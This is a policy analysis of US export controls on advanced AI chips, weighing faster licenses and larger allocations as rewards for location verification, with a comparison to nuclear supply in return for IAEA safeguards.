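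The plan would exclude China and Russia because, Burga argues, a hostile state that possesses the chips has the best chance of defeating their protections. In a 2025 working paper for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, Tim Fist, Burga and Vivek Chilukuri also favor using export access to reward chip security in allied and neutral countries. Excluding China and Russia does little to weaken the incentive, since Beijing's rationing of the H200 suggests that easier American licenses would not have moved many chips into China anyway.

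The US government has come close to adopting the idea but has never tried it. The AI Diffusion Rule offered one kind of advance approval only to companies that could verify that their chips had stayed in the approved country, and it named signal timing as a possible method. That offer ended with the rest of the scheme. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to explore using new and existing location verification features to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern, but it did not promise faster licenses to anyone who used them.

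### Which checks deserve a reward

If BIS accepts a weak location check, smugglers will use it to get licenses faster. The choice of verification method therefore matters more when it affects licensing than when BIS only collects location data for its own investigations.

The CSET study introduced earlier is the most systematic comparison. It covers five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation covers satellite positioning, pings, and methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to. Every method except physical inspections and pings failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. Video inspections are hard to secure because the owner decides where to point the camera.

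CSET then compared the cost-effectiveness of the two remaining methods, physical inspections and pings. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would find in each scenario. Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings.

With so many scenarios, the result is unlikely to depend on one convenient guess about costs or smuggling rates. But all the scenarios come from the same model, so a mistake in the model would affect all of them. For instance, if the model understated how easily smugglers can fake a chip's replies, running it 10 million times would not correct the error.

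CSET recommends that BIS initially accept any method that meets all four of the study's criteria. This would help owners of chips like the H200. These chips lack the attestation that Nvidia's location software relies on, but an inspector can still count them. The policy would also exclude inventory software and video calls, even if buyers find them cheaper.

The scale of smuggling gives BIS a reason to reward good data. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed just over ten schemes, and Feldgoise warns that nobody knows what share of the total they represent.

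### The Chip Security Act

Congress may require location checks before BIS offers a reward for them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment for every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has been illegally diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are feasible at enactment.

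The definition of a mechanism covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. It also covers ping-based checks and declarations by the companies themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Commerce would decide which to require. If it required only audits, a chip with no governance feature could comply, so the committee's text mandates verification but not necessarily governed chips.

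Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the word "periodic" allows audits on a predictable schedule. The criticism is fair because a data center that has sold some of its chips could borrow replacements before the auditors arrive, although checking serial numbers would make that harder. Rehman also thinks the one-year deadline is much too long and notes that the original bill of May 2025 set shorter deadlines.

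Congressional leaders had not released the defense bill's final text as of December 4, 2026, but Faisal describes the negotiated version of the Chip Security Act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. CSET found inventory tools, among other methods, insecure, so much of the Act's effect depends on its final wording and on how Commerce implements it.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new", "untested" and potentially infeasible. Foster says Nvidia's staff told him otherwise, but his account is secondhand, and as a cosponsor he wants the bill to pass. He said the staff never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation, Newsroom America reports.

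Events since then have mostly answered the objection that location verification is infeasible, at least for recent chips. Nvidia would be unlikely to require its foreign neocloud customers to use its location software if the software could not work. The bill also requires only feasible techniques, and site visits by auditors are clearly feasible. The objection that location verification is "untested" is stronger. Nvidia's software has so far run mainly for customers who chose it, so its record is weak evidence of how it would perform against a smuggler trying to defeat it.

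A mandate would remove much of the room for a license preference. If every exported chip has to come with some form of verification, having it no longer distinguishes one applicant from another, and BIS cannot reward everyone with a place at the front of the line. There would still be three uses for a preference:

- Before the deadline, which would fall in late 2027 if the bill becomes law this month on the committee's terms, BIS could reward companies that adopt checks early.
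- After it, BIS could give faster approval to buyers who accept pings when the law would let them get by with an audit or a declaration.
- BIS could reward features that the law does not require, such as the throttling in Burga's plan.

Burga himself thinks mandating ping-based checks is reasonable, because advanced chips already have the functions these checks need. He would keep the reward for features that companies have yet to develop, which seems a sensible division.

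### The license requirement for five countries

Faster licenses are an incentive only to the extent that the default export rules restrict access to chips. A company that can already import chips freely gains nothing from a faster license.

Until recently, many Southeast Asian buyers were in this position. After BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a locally owned cloud company in Malaysia generally needed no license for Nvidia's best chips. *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that only the older license requirement, for companies with parents in Macau or arms-embargoed countries, still applied there. Faster licensing therefore gave an honest Malaysian company no reason to accept location checks.

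Since November 19, 2026, the remote-access rule mentioned earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has also required a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the State Department or the White House.

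American companies are exempt from the five-country requirement. A chip bound for a data center in Malaysia needs no license if the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States. The shipper has to file reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

BIS's summary of the rule includes no benefit for location verification. The exemption depends on the parent company's nationality and on the reports. A Malaysian-owned data center in Johor, in southern Malaysia, needs a license even if all its chips respond to a location check every hour, while an American-owned one next door can receive chips without a license even if they never respond to one. A licensing officer might still count location checks in the Malaysian-owned center's favor, but buyers can't plan on that because the rule doesn't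 promise it.

Some companies that sell chip-tracking products tell customers that verification will speed up export approval. They profit when customers believe this, and BIS has not published approval times for applications with and without verification, which would be needed to check the claim. It may turn out to be right, especially if officials with many new applications look for quick ways to sort them.

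BIS could easily turn the new requirement into an inducement, for example by extending the American exemption to local companies whose chips pass regular location checks. The agency is taking public comments until January 19, 2027, so supporters of verification can propose this. The five governments also have a reason to back such a scheme, because BIS warns in the rule that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

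The worse the ordinary licensing process is, the more buyers will accept to avoid it, which creates an awkward incentive for BIS. The staff shortages that CSET found at BIS therefore make faster review more valuable to buyers, but also harder to deliver. With a fixed number of reviewers, moving some applications forward makes the others wait longer, and once most applicants accept verification, they mostly wait behind one another. Verification shortens the average wait only if it reduces officials' work on each application, for instance by sparing them an on-site check.

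### What a 90-day wait costs

The value of a faster license depends on what the chips would have earned during the wait. Suppose a neocloud in Malaysia has ordered 10,000 chips to rent out, and its data center is ready. A 90-day wait is a reasonable assumption because a 1995 executive order gives agencies 90 days to resolve most license applications, though the clock can stop while they wait for information.

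Over 90 days, 10,000 chips could run for 10,000 × 90 × 24 = 21.6 million hours. Assume that customers rent them for 80 percent of those hours. Assume also that each chip costs 30 cents an hour to run, including 13 cents for electricity, and that the company avoids this cost while it waits. In 2025, H100s commonly rented for about $2 to $3 an hour and newer Blackwell chips for more. Rental prices move quickly, so the table covers a range:

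| Rental price per chip-hour | Lost revenue | Running costs avoided | Net loss | Net loss per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $34.6 million | $6.5 million | $28.1 million | $2,800 |
| $3 | $51.8 million | $6.5 million | $45.4 million | $4,500 |
| $4 | $69.1 million | $6.5 million | $62.6 million | $6,300 |
| $5 | $86.4 million | $6.5 million | $79.9 million | $8,000 |

At $3 an hour, each day of delay costs about $50 per chip, or half a million dollars for the whole order. If verification cut the wait from 90 days to 30, it would be worth about $3,000 per chip.

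These figures are somewhat high, because the company loses the first 90 days of rent but may gain 90 days at the end of the chips' lives, at a lower rent since newer chips will have pushed prices down. If rental prices start at $3 and fall by 25 percent a year, and each chip works for four years after it arrives, the 90-day delay costs about $3,400 per chip instead of $4,500. If prices fall by only 10 percent a year, it costs about $1,800. But a company that has already paid for its chips also loses interest on the money, and one that misses a customer's deadline may lose the whole contract.

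A higher chance of approval is also valuable to buyers. In the invented example in the first section, the American chip is worth $8,000 more to the buyer than the best alternative. If verification raises the chance of approval from 60 to 90 percent, it adds an expected 0.3 × $8,000 = $2,400 per chip, not counting the value of any time saved.

A preference of this size would sway only some buyers. The buyer in the first section who put the cost of monitoring at $15,000 needed an inducement of $7,000. At $50 a day, BIS would have to save that buyer about 140 days. The buyer who stood to lose $100,000 by revealing the chip's location needed $92,000, so BIS would have to save about five years. That is longer than the chip's working life in this example, so faster licensing could not persuade that buyer.

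A faster license benefits the buyer once, when the chips arrive, but the monitoring lasts as long as the chips run. A company that never plans to buy again could accept location checks, get its license early and then take the chips offline. BIS can discourage this by making each new license depend on whether the company's existing chips still respond to location checks. That gives a growing neocloud a strong reason to keep them connected, but it has no effect on a shell company that intended to place only one order.

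## Larger country and company allocations in return for verification

An *allocation* is the total computing power a country or company may import under an export rule. A license preference can make approval of a shipment faster or more likely, but it doesn't raise that total. Suppose a company wants 20,000 chips and its limit is 10,000. Cutting the review from 90 days to 30 would bring the first 10,000 two months sooner, but the company still couldn't import the rest. A higher limit for companies that can show where their chips are could be worth far more to it than a faster review.

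BIS designed a detailed scheme of this kind, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but never enforced it. The US government has since decided chip quantities country by country, and has mostly asked for things other than verification in return.

### Country caps in the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the rule in its last days in office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a license requirement for advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world, then treated destinations in three ways:

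- Companies based in the United States or 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could generally import chips to those countries without a license once they had certified that they would follow certain conditions.
- The arms-embargoed group and Macau stayed under a presumption of denial.
- Every other country, from Poland and Israel to India and Brazil, got a cap. BIS would presume approval until the country's licensed imports reached the cap, and refuse after that.

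Each country's cap was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 combined, regardless of its size, so India and Malta had the same limit. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so each country could import about 50,000 of them over the three years. With Nvidia's newer B200, at 36,000 TPP, the same cap allowed about 22,000 chips.

Only licensed chips counted toward the cap. Small orders were exempt, so 30 shell companies importing 1,700 H100s each could have brought in another 50,000 a year if BIS didn't notice that the companies were connected. Chips also stopped counting once their owners lost, resold or relocated them. That is reasonable for a chip that burns out, but an owner who reported a smuggled chip as lost would have freed room under the cap for a replacement. A cap with this provision needs some way to check where missing chips went.

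### How buyers could exceed the cap

BIS offered more computing power to governments and companies that accepted conditions. A government could as much as double its country's cap by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. A company could apply to become a *national validated end user* under a version of the 2024 data center program that covered one country at a time. Each approved company had its own limit, which did not count against the country's cap, and several could operate in the same country.

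| Who could import | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| All ordinary license holders in a country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, with government assurances | up to 1,580 million | up to 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same, late 2026 | 4,273 million | 270,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

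By 2027, one approved company could have owned more than six times as much computing power as all the unapproved companies in its country could import together. BIS intended this difference as an incentive, writing that the caps would "encourage such entities to meet the conditions" for approved status. Approved companies also faced limits, which BIS set about a year behind the computing clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

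In the *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security asked applicants to describe their ability to verify that chips had not left the approved country, for example by checking "the ping times to nearby secure servers". This is the closest the US government has come to offering a larger allocation in return for location checks.

However, the condition was fairly loose. Describing an ability to check is easier than checking every week, and BIS set no standard for accuracy or frequency. BIS could add requirements in riskier countries, but the text does not commit it to doing so.

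BIS put the question about verifying location only to applicants for national status. Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for a *universal* status that let them build data centers in most of the world. They had to report their chips at each site twice a year, but BIS instead limited where they could put their computing power. They could place at most 25 percent outside the allied group and at most 7 percent in any one country there, and American companies had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of 2 million H100s could have put 140,000 of them in Malaysia, nearly three times Malaysia's own cap.

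Approved status would have been expensive. Companies would have had to meet the US government's high-security standard for cloud services, keep windows out of server rooms, and have either roving guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.

Approved companies also had to show that they no longer depended on advanced AI chips from Chinese suppliers. Without this condition, a company could have accepted monitoring on its Nvidia chips and run its most sensitive work on Huawei chips. A buyer with something to hide would therefore have had to accept monitoring and also stop relying on Chinese chips for the work it wanted to conceal.

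### Why the rule never took effect

Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the rule, but that week BIS announced that it would not enforce it. According to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, BIS argued that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Nvidia had publicly opposed the rule, and American partners and allies had also protested, according to Morrison Foerster.

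The European Union shows why partners objected. Only ten of its 27 members were in the favored group, so a company in Warsaw would have faced a cap that a competitor in Berlin would not, even though both are in the EU's single market. The European Commission raised concerns on the day of the announcement.

These objections are more to ranking countries than to verification. BIS could have given every country outside the arms-embargoed group the same cap and the same way to exceed it. Allies would still have disliked the cap, but a Polish company willing to accept location checks would have had the same terms as a German one. Nvidia would still have objected, since any binding cap reduces its sales.

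BIS then tried to write a replacement. It sent a final rule to the White House budget office on February 26, 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a Chinese analysis critical of US policy, pieces together the plan from press leaks. The rules would have depended on the size of the purchase:

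- Buyers of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have had a limited exemption.
- Larger buyers would probably have needed US approval before they could seek a license.
- A single company wanting more than 200,000 would have needed security assurances from its government and "matching investment" in American AI.

A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect President Trump's position. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at the Institute for Progress, thought the draft could help limit the spread of the technology. But he worried that the administration wanted worldwide licensing for leverage in negotiations with allies rather than for security.

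In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including its caps, in the same document that imposed the five-country license requirement. No company had received a larger allocation for verifying its chips' location, so there is no direct evidence of how many would have accepted the terms.

### Deals with Gulf governments

The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have plenty of money and energy for data centers, but from October 2023 they needed US licenses for advanced AI chips. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes the region's plans as a huge bet on Nvidia. The US government was therefore in a good position to ask for verification.

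Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement could let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, about a fifth of them for G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company. Nvidia said the same month that it would supply Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, with 18,000 chips at first and several hundred thousand over five years.

The first licenses were smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized exports equivalent to as many as 35,000 Blackwell chips to the two companies. It is unclear whether this limit applied to each company or to both combined. If the chips were B200s, 35,000 of them would have a total TPP of 1.26 billion, or 1.6 times the Diffusion Rule's three-year cap for a country. If the two companies had to split the 35,000 equally, each country would have stayed within the old cap.

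The Commerce Department attached security and reporting requirements to the licenses. According to Fudan University, the UAE had also agreed to remove Huawei equipment and to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. The terms Fudan describes do not include location checks by the chips themselves. Removing Huawei equipment resembles the Diffusion Rule's condition on Chinese suppliers, but the investment pledge gives BIS no information about where a chip is.

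In July 2026 the United States went further and loosened several kinds of export control on the UAE (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The UAE government can now get advanced chips without a license, as can approved companies including G42, its subsidiary Core42, and the local operations of American companies such as Amazon and xAI. Freifeld lists the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there as reasons for the change. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* also presents it as a reward for wartime support.

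License-free access leaves BIS with much less to offer later. It can no longer hold back G42's next license if the company's existing chips stop responding to location checks. BIS would have to threaten to revoke that access from a wartime partner, a far more serious diplomatic step than delaying a shipment.

Qatar got its own agreement on November 23, 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) values it at tens of billions of dollars. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's official term for AI.) The deal covers 300,000 chips, up to 200,000 of them for American-owned data centers in Qatar, according to Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). iFynx's *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026) reports that the other 100,000 are for Qai, a Qatari AI company, that the agreement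 runs through 2028, and that Washington has not published some of the details.

If all 300,000 chips were B200s, they would have nearly 14 times the computing power of the old country cap. Qai's share alone would be more than four times the cap, though still below the 2027 limit for one approved company. Under the Diffusion Rule, Qai could have imported that much only by getting approved status, and its application would have had to explain how it could verify that the chips stayed in Qatar.

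Deliveries are harder to track than permissions. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in the UAE under earlier licenses. By TPP, this is roughly 7,000 H100s. The largest UAE project, Stargate UAE, is a planned one-gigawatt cluster on a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported in October 2026 that its first 200 megawatts should start operating this year. Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks draw about 145 kilowatts each, so 200 megawatts could power close to 100,000 chips, or somewhat fewer after accounting for cooling. The number of chips installed may be much lower. Qatar's deal is too recent to have produced much.

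The Gulf deals make verification easier in one way, because a few enormous data centers are easier to inspect than hundreds of small ones. American companies will also run many of these centers, and auditors could probably keep track of the chips there without pings. But the two governments keep the security terms private, so outsiders can't assess them and companies elsewhere can't learn from them what they would have to do to get more chips.

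### The American AI Exports Program

The administration's other replacement for caps, the American AI Exports Program, promotes exports without setting quantities. Trump ordered the program in July 2025, and the Commerce Department opened it to proposals for 90 days from April 1, 2026. Groups of companies led by American industry propose packages that combine chips, data storage, AI models, cybersecurity and applications. According to Fudan University, "pre-set" groups must cover every layer of the package and be ready to sell to many countries, while "on-demand" groups form around one opportunity and need only supply what that deal requires.

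The Commerce Secretary chooses the groups after consulting the State and Energy Departments, among others. A foreign buyer then deals with suppliers that the US government has already endorsed, which may make a purchase simpler. Unlike an allocation, however, endorsement does not entitle the buyer to a certain number of chips.

The program's required layers do not include location verification, but Commerce could still favor packages that include it when choosing between groups. Suppliers would then have a reason to build location checks into what they sell, and foreign buyers would not have to decide separately whether to accept them. This would work best with governments that want a complete system and have no strong preference about its parts.

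### The GAIN AI Act

Congress has considered allocating scarce chips differently, by putting American buyers first. According to Fudan University's summary, the GAIN AI Act would have barred chipmakers from exporting chips with a TPP above 4,800 until they had met American demand. Senator Jim Banks backed the act before his AI Overwatch Act. The Senate put a version in its defense authorization bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final law.

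The bill allocated chips by customers' nationality. Suppose Nvidia can make 100,000 chips in a quarter. American customers want 90,000, and foreign customers want 30,000, including 10,000 for companies that accept location checks. The Americans get all 90,000, and the foreign customers compete for the remaining 10,000. A foreign company that accepts location checks has no better claim to those chips than one that refuses.

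A security argument for preferring American buyers is that US courts and investigators can reach them more easily. But a company in Johor can't qualify for that preference by changing its behavior, so the preference gives it no reason to change what it buys. If the law had put verified foreign buyers second in line, they would have received all 10,000 remaining chips and unverified foreign buyers none. That would be a strong incentive during a shortage, but a very weak one once Nvidia could fill every order.

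The supply conditions in the H200 offer to China and the AI Overwatch Act are weaker forms of the same idea.

### When a higher limit changes a buyer's choice

A larger allocation is worth something only to a buyer who would otherwise run into the limit. Let *K* be the number of chips a company can import without verification, and *N* the larger number it wants and could import with it. Let *S* be how much more a governed chip is worth to the company than its best alternative, before counting the monitoring cost *c*. Verification brings *N* − *K* extra chips, but the company has to accept monitoring on all *N*. It gains from the exchange when

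*S* × (*N* − *K*) > *c* × *N*

In the first section's invented example, *S* was $8,000. With a limit of 10,000 unverified chips, the most that a company would put up with is:

| Chips the company wants | Highest acceptable monitoring cost per chip |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | $0 |
| 12,000 | $1,300 |
| 20,000 | $4,000 |
| 50,000 | $6,400 |
| 100,000 | $7,200 |

The buyer who put the cost of monitoring at $3,000 per chip would accept monitoring only if it wanted more than 16,000 chips. The buyer who put it at $15,000 would refuse at any size, because the extra chips are never worth more than $8,000 each. If no ungoverned chips are available, the alternative to another Nvidia chip is no chip at all, so *S* rises to $20,000 and a company that wants 100,000 chips would accept monitoring costs of up to $18,000 per chip. Caps therefore work better while Huawei has few chips to spare for foreign customers.

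The same reasoning applies to countries. A country whose companies would import 5,000 H100s by 2027 had no reason to seek a limit above 50,000, and this was probably true of most countries that the Diffusion Rule capped. Israel, though, would have reached its cap. Dow Jones reports that Nvidia expects its partners to use more than 200,000 Blackwell and Rubin chips there by 2030. BIS could make the cap matter to smaller countries by lowering it, but that would antagonize many governments to influence a small share of the world's chips.

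A negotiated deal avoids this problem because officials can offer a quantity the other side badly wants. But they have to trade verification off against Washington's other demands. Suppose 300,000 chips are each worth $8,000 more to a Gulf government than its best alternative, or $2.4 billion in total, and verification would cost it $3,000 per chip, or $900 million. If the United States also asks for investments that earn the government $2 billion less than it could make elsewhere, the total cost is $2.9 billion, which exceeds the benefit, so the government will refuse. The negotiators then have to give up some of the investment or some of the verification, and they may favor the investment because a president can announce it at a press conference.

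## Nuclear supply in return for IAEA safeguards

Governments have traded nuclear technology for inspections since the 1950s. Countries that wanted reactors, fuel and training got them from a small number of suppliers and, in return, let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they weren't making bombs. These checks are known as *safeguards*, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes their core as a form of accounting. Inspectors track all the nuclear material in a country, and seals and cameras help them notice if any of it leaves.

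Some researchers want the same exchange for AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which a country could import large numbers of advanced chips only if an international agency found that it complied with agreed rules.

Supplying nuclear technology in return for safeguards is delicate because the same technology can serve power stations or weapons. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. An *enrichment* plant that makes reactor fuel can also make uranium for bombs. Reactors create plutonium as they run, and a *reprocessing* plant can extract it from the used fuel. Suppliers have therefore been much more willing to sell reactors and fuel than enrichment or reprocessing plants.

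### How the terms tightened

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 8, 1953, and the agency began work in 1957. The United States also made agreements with individual countries. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) describes the 1956 US agreement with South Korea, which provided six kilograms of low-enriched uranium for research. South Korea could not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel using American materials without US consent.

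The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 turned such deals into a general rule. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. Two provisions deal with supply:

- Article III.2 forbids members to provide nuclear material, or equipment designed to process, use or produce it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards.
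- Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information.

Article III.2 required safeguards only on the material connected with a sale, so a country outside the treaty could buy one reactor under safeguards and run another without them.

India exploded a nuclear device on May 18, 1974. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a reactor that Canada had supplied, but India insisted that it had kept its agreement because the explosion was "peaceful", according to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group. The main nuclear suppliers, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, then began meeting to agree on common export rules, and these meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In September 1975 Canada argued for *full-scope safeguards*, meaning international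 inspection of all of a country's nuclear material, not only what one supplier sold it. France wanted safeguards only on the sensitive items in each sale, and the group did not adopt Canada's proposal.

The United States went further on its own. Since 1954, US law had required a cooperation agreement with any country receiving major nuclear exports. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 tightened the terms of these agreements and made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply to countries that the NPT does not recognize as nuclear powers. India refused, so it lost its American fuel for the reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai. France took over the supply in 1982. The whole suppliers' group did not adopt the American condition until 1992, which left countries that refused it with few suppliers.

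### South Korea's reprocessing plant

South Korea began talks with France about reprocessing in 1972 and signed a contract for a plant on April 12, 1975. It had just ratified the NPT, which Canada required before selling it a reactor. In September the IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement for the French plant, so the sale complied with the treaty.

Washington opposed the sale anyway. In *Korean Reprocessing*, a State Department memorandum, Habib and Lord (1975) warned that the plant could produce enough plutonium for several bombs a year if South Korea abandoned its commitments. Inspectors can report that a country has broken its promises, but the country still has the plant. Similarly, if a data center's owner stops answering location checks, BIS learns that something is wrong, but the owner still has the chips.

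The United States and Canada threatened reactor deals that South Korea wanted more than its planned French reprocessing plant. In a 1975 memorandum to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, White House aides Jan Lodal and David Elliott described a proposed warning to Seoul that buying the plant could jeopardize an American loan for its second US-built power reactor. Under the proposal, the United States would also offer to support South Korea's participation in a shared regional reprocessing plant. Canada delayed its reactor deal with South Korea until Seoul gave up the French plant.

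The United States also had to persuade France, which said it wouldn't object to a cancellation if its company got back the roughly $4 million it had spent. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing also wanted American missile technology and a powerful computer. Choi and Lee argue that better relations with Washington made him willing to delay the sale, even though France's atomic energy commission wanted to go ahead.

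South Korea sought favorable terms for giving up the plant. In December 1975 it asked for "concrete information" about the aid it would receive, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). Washington replied that it would send experts after the cancellation. Seoul canceled the plant in January 1976. American and Korean officials met twice that year to discuss further nuclear support, but they did not revise the restrictive cooperation agreement.

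In the buyer's comparison, the French plant had a low *v*<sub>u</sub> and a high *r*. Lodal and Elliott judged that South Korea's power industry would not need reprocessing for several years and that losing the reactors would have hurt it badly. They were less confident about the long run, because Seoul could still go to another supplier or build a plant itself.

### Strict terms for the Emirates and an exception for India

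The United Arab Emirates accepted the strictest terms. Under its 2009 agreement with the United States, it gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its territory and agreed to broader IAEA inspections before American exports could begin. It then ordered four reactors from South Korea, which had by then become a supplier itself. The UAE probably sacrificed little, because it had announced in 2008 that it did not intend to make its own fuel. The agreement also let it ask for new terms if the United States offered another Middle Eastern country a better deal.

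Supporters call the ban on fuel-making the "Gold Standard". Taiwan accepted the ban too, but Cleary reports in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* that a senior State Department official promptly said she disliked the term. Calling the ban a standard invites other customers to ask why they should meet it, and American diplomats wanted room to negotiate.

India got much looser terms. It had never joined the NPT and had tested nuclear weapons again in 1998, so a US agreement with India needed an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes. The group granted one in September 2008. India agreed to place 14 of its 22 existing or planned reactors under safeguards and to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, but kept the other eight reactors and its weapons program outside inspection.

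The 2008 deal with India brought more of its reactors under inspection. But it also weakened other countries' incentive to accept full-scope safeguards, because a strategically important country could now hope to get nuclear supplies without them. China soon went ahead with two more reactors for Pakistan, which also refused full-scope safeguards, and governments that had just made an exception for India were in a poor position to object.

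Strategic favors were already common in nuclear trade. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, analyzed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found strong evidence that suppliers' strategic interests explained who got help, and very little evidence that nonproliferation norms did. The UAE's license-free access to chips after its help against Iran fits this pattern.

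### The Khan network

Some buyers avoided the suppliers' group. In the 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs for uranium enrichment centrifuges from his workplace in the Netherlands. He used them to build up Pakistan's enrichment program. From the late 1980s, his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Malaysian factory made parts for Libya, and companies in Dubai forwarded shipments. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons program two months later. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

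Iran and Libya had joined the NPT and accepted inspections. They used the open market for their declared programs and Khan's network for undeclared work. A company could similarly run its public business on governed chips and buy smuggled ones for work it wants to hide.

But Khan's customers were buying the means to make their own bomb material, so a few successful deliveries could end their dependence on suppliers. A smuggled GPU does not help its buyer make more GPUs, so chip smugglers have to keep delivering, which gives investigators more chances to catch them.

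### Whether civil nuclear help spreads weapons

Inspections might be of little value if the technology that suppliers provide in return makes weapons programs more likely. Fuhrmann (2009) argues in *Spreading Temptation* that it does. Using the same agreements and several case studies, he found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programs and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. He also found that even training scientists raised the risk.

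*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) is a set of responses to Fuhrmann. Kroenig's research points to a narrower danger, from sensitive help such as enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs. The distinction matters for policy because suppliers can refuse to sell those items while still selling reactors.

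Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, tested power reactors instead of agreements. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data had signed agreements related to nuclear power without ever starting to build a power reactor. Miller looked at each country in each year from 1954 to 2000 and asked whether it started a weapons program the following year. The number of programs in the table follows from his rates:

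| Country's situation | Country-years | Weapons programs started | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| No reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

The relationship between nuclear energy and weapons programs depends on whether reactors under construction count as nuclear energy. Miller ran nine regressions, some with controls for wealth, industry and security threats. Nuclear energy was associated with a lower chance of a weapons program in seven of them, but none of the nine results was statistically significant. With reactors under construction included and controls for wealth and industry, countries with nuclear energy had 40 percent higher odds of starting a weapons program. Industrial capacity was associated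 with odds about seven times as high.

These tests can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction, because they cover only 15 weapons programs. One more program in a country with an operating reactor would have doubled the rate in the table's first row and put it above the rate in the second. Miller acknowledges the limited statistical power but reasonably argues that the data do not support a large effect.

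He has better evidence for why the effect might be small. Civil nuclear trade gave outsiders facilities to monitor and supplies they could cut off. Among 60 declassified US assessments of weapons programs, American intelligence underestimated the program in 15 percent of cases when the country had a reactor operating or under construction, and in 52 percent when it did not. Countries pursuing weapons were under US sanctions in 29 percent of years if they had a nuclear energy program, and in 9 percent if they did not.

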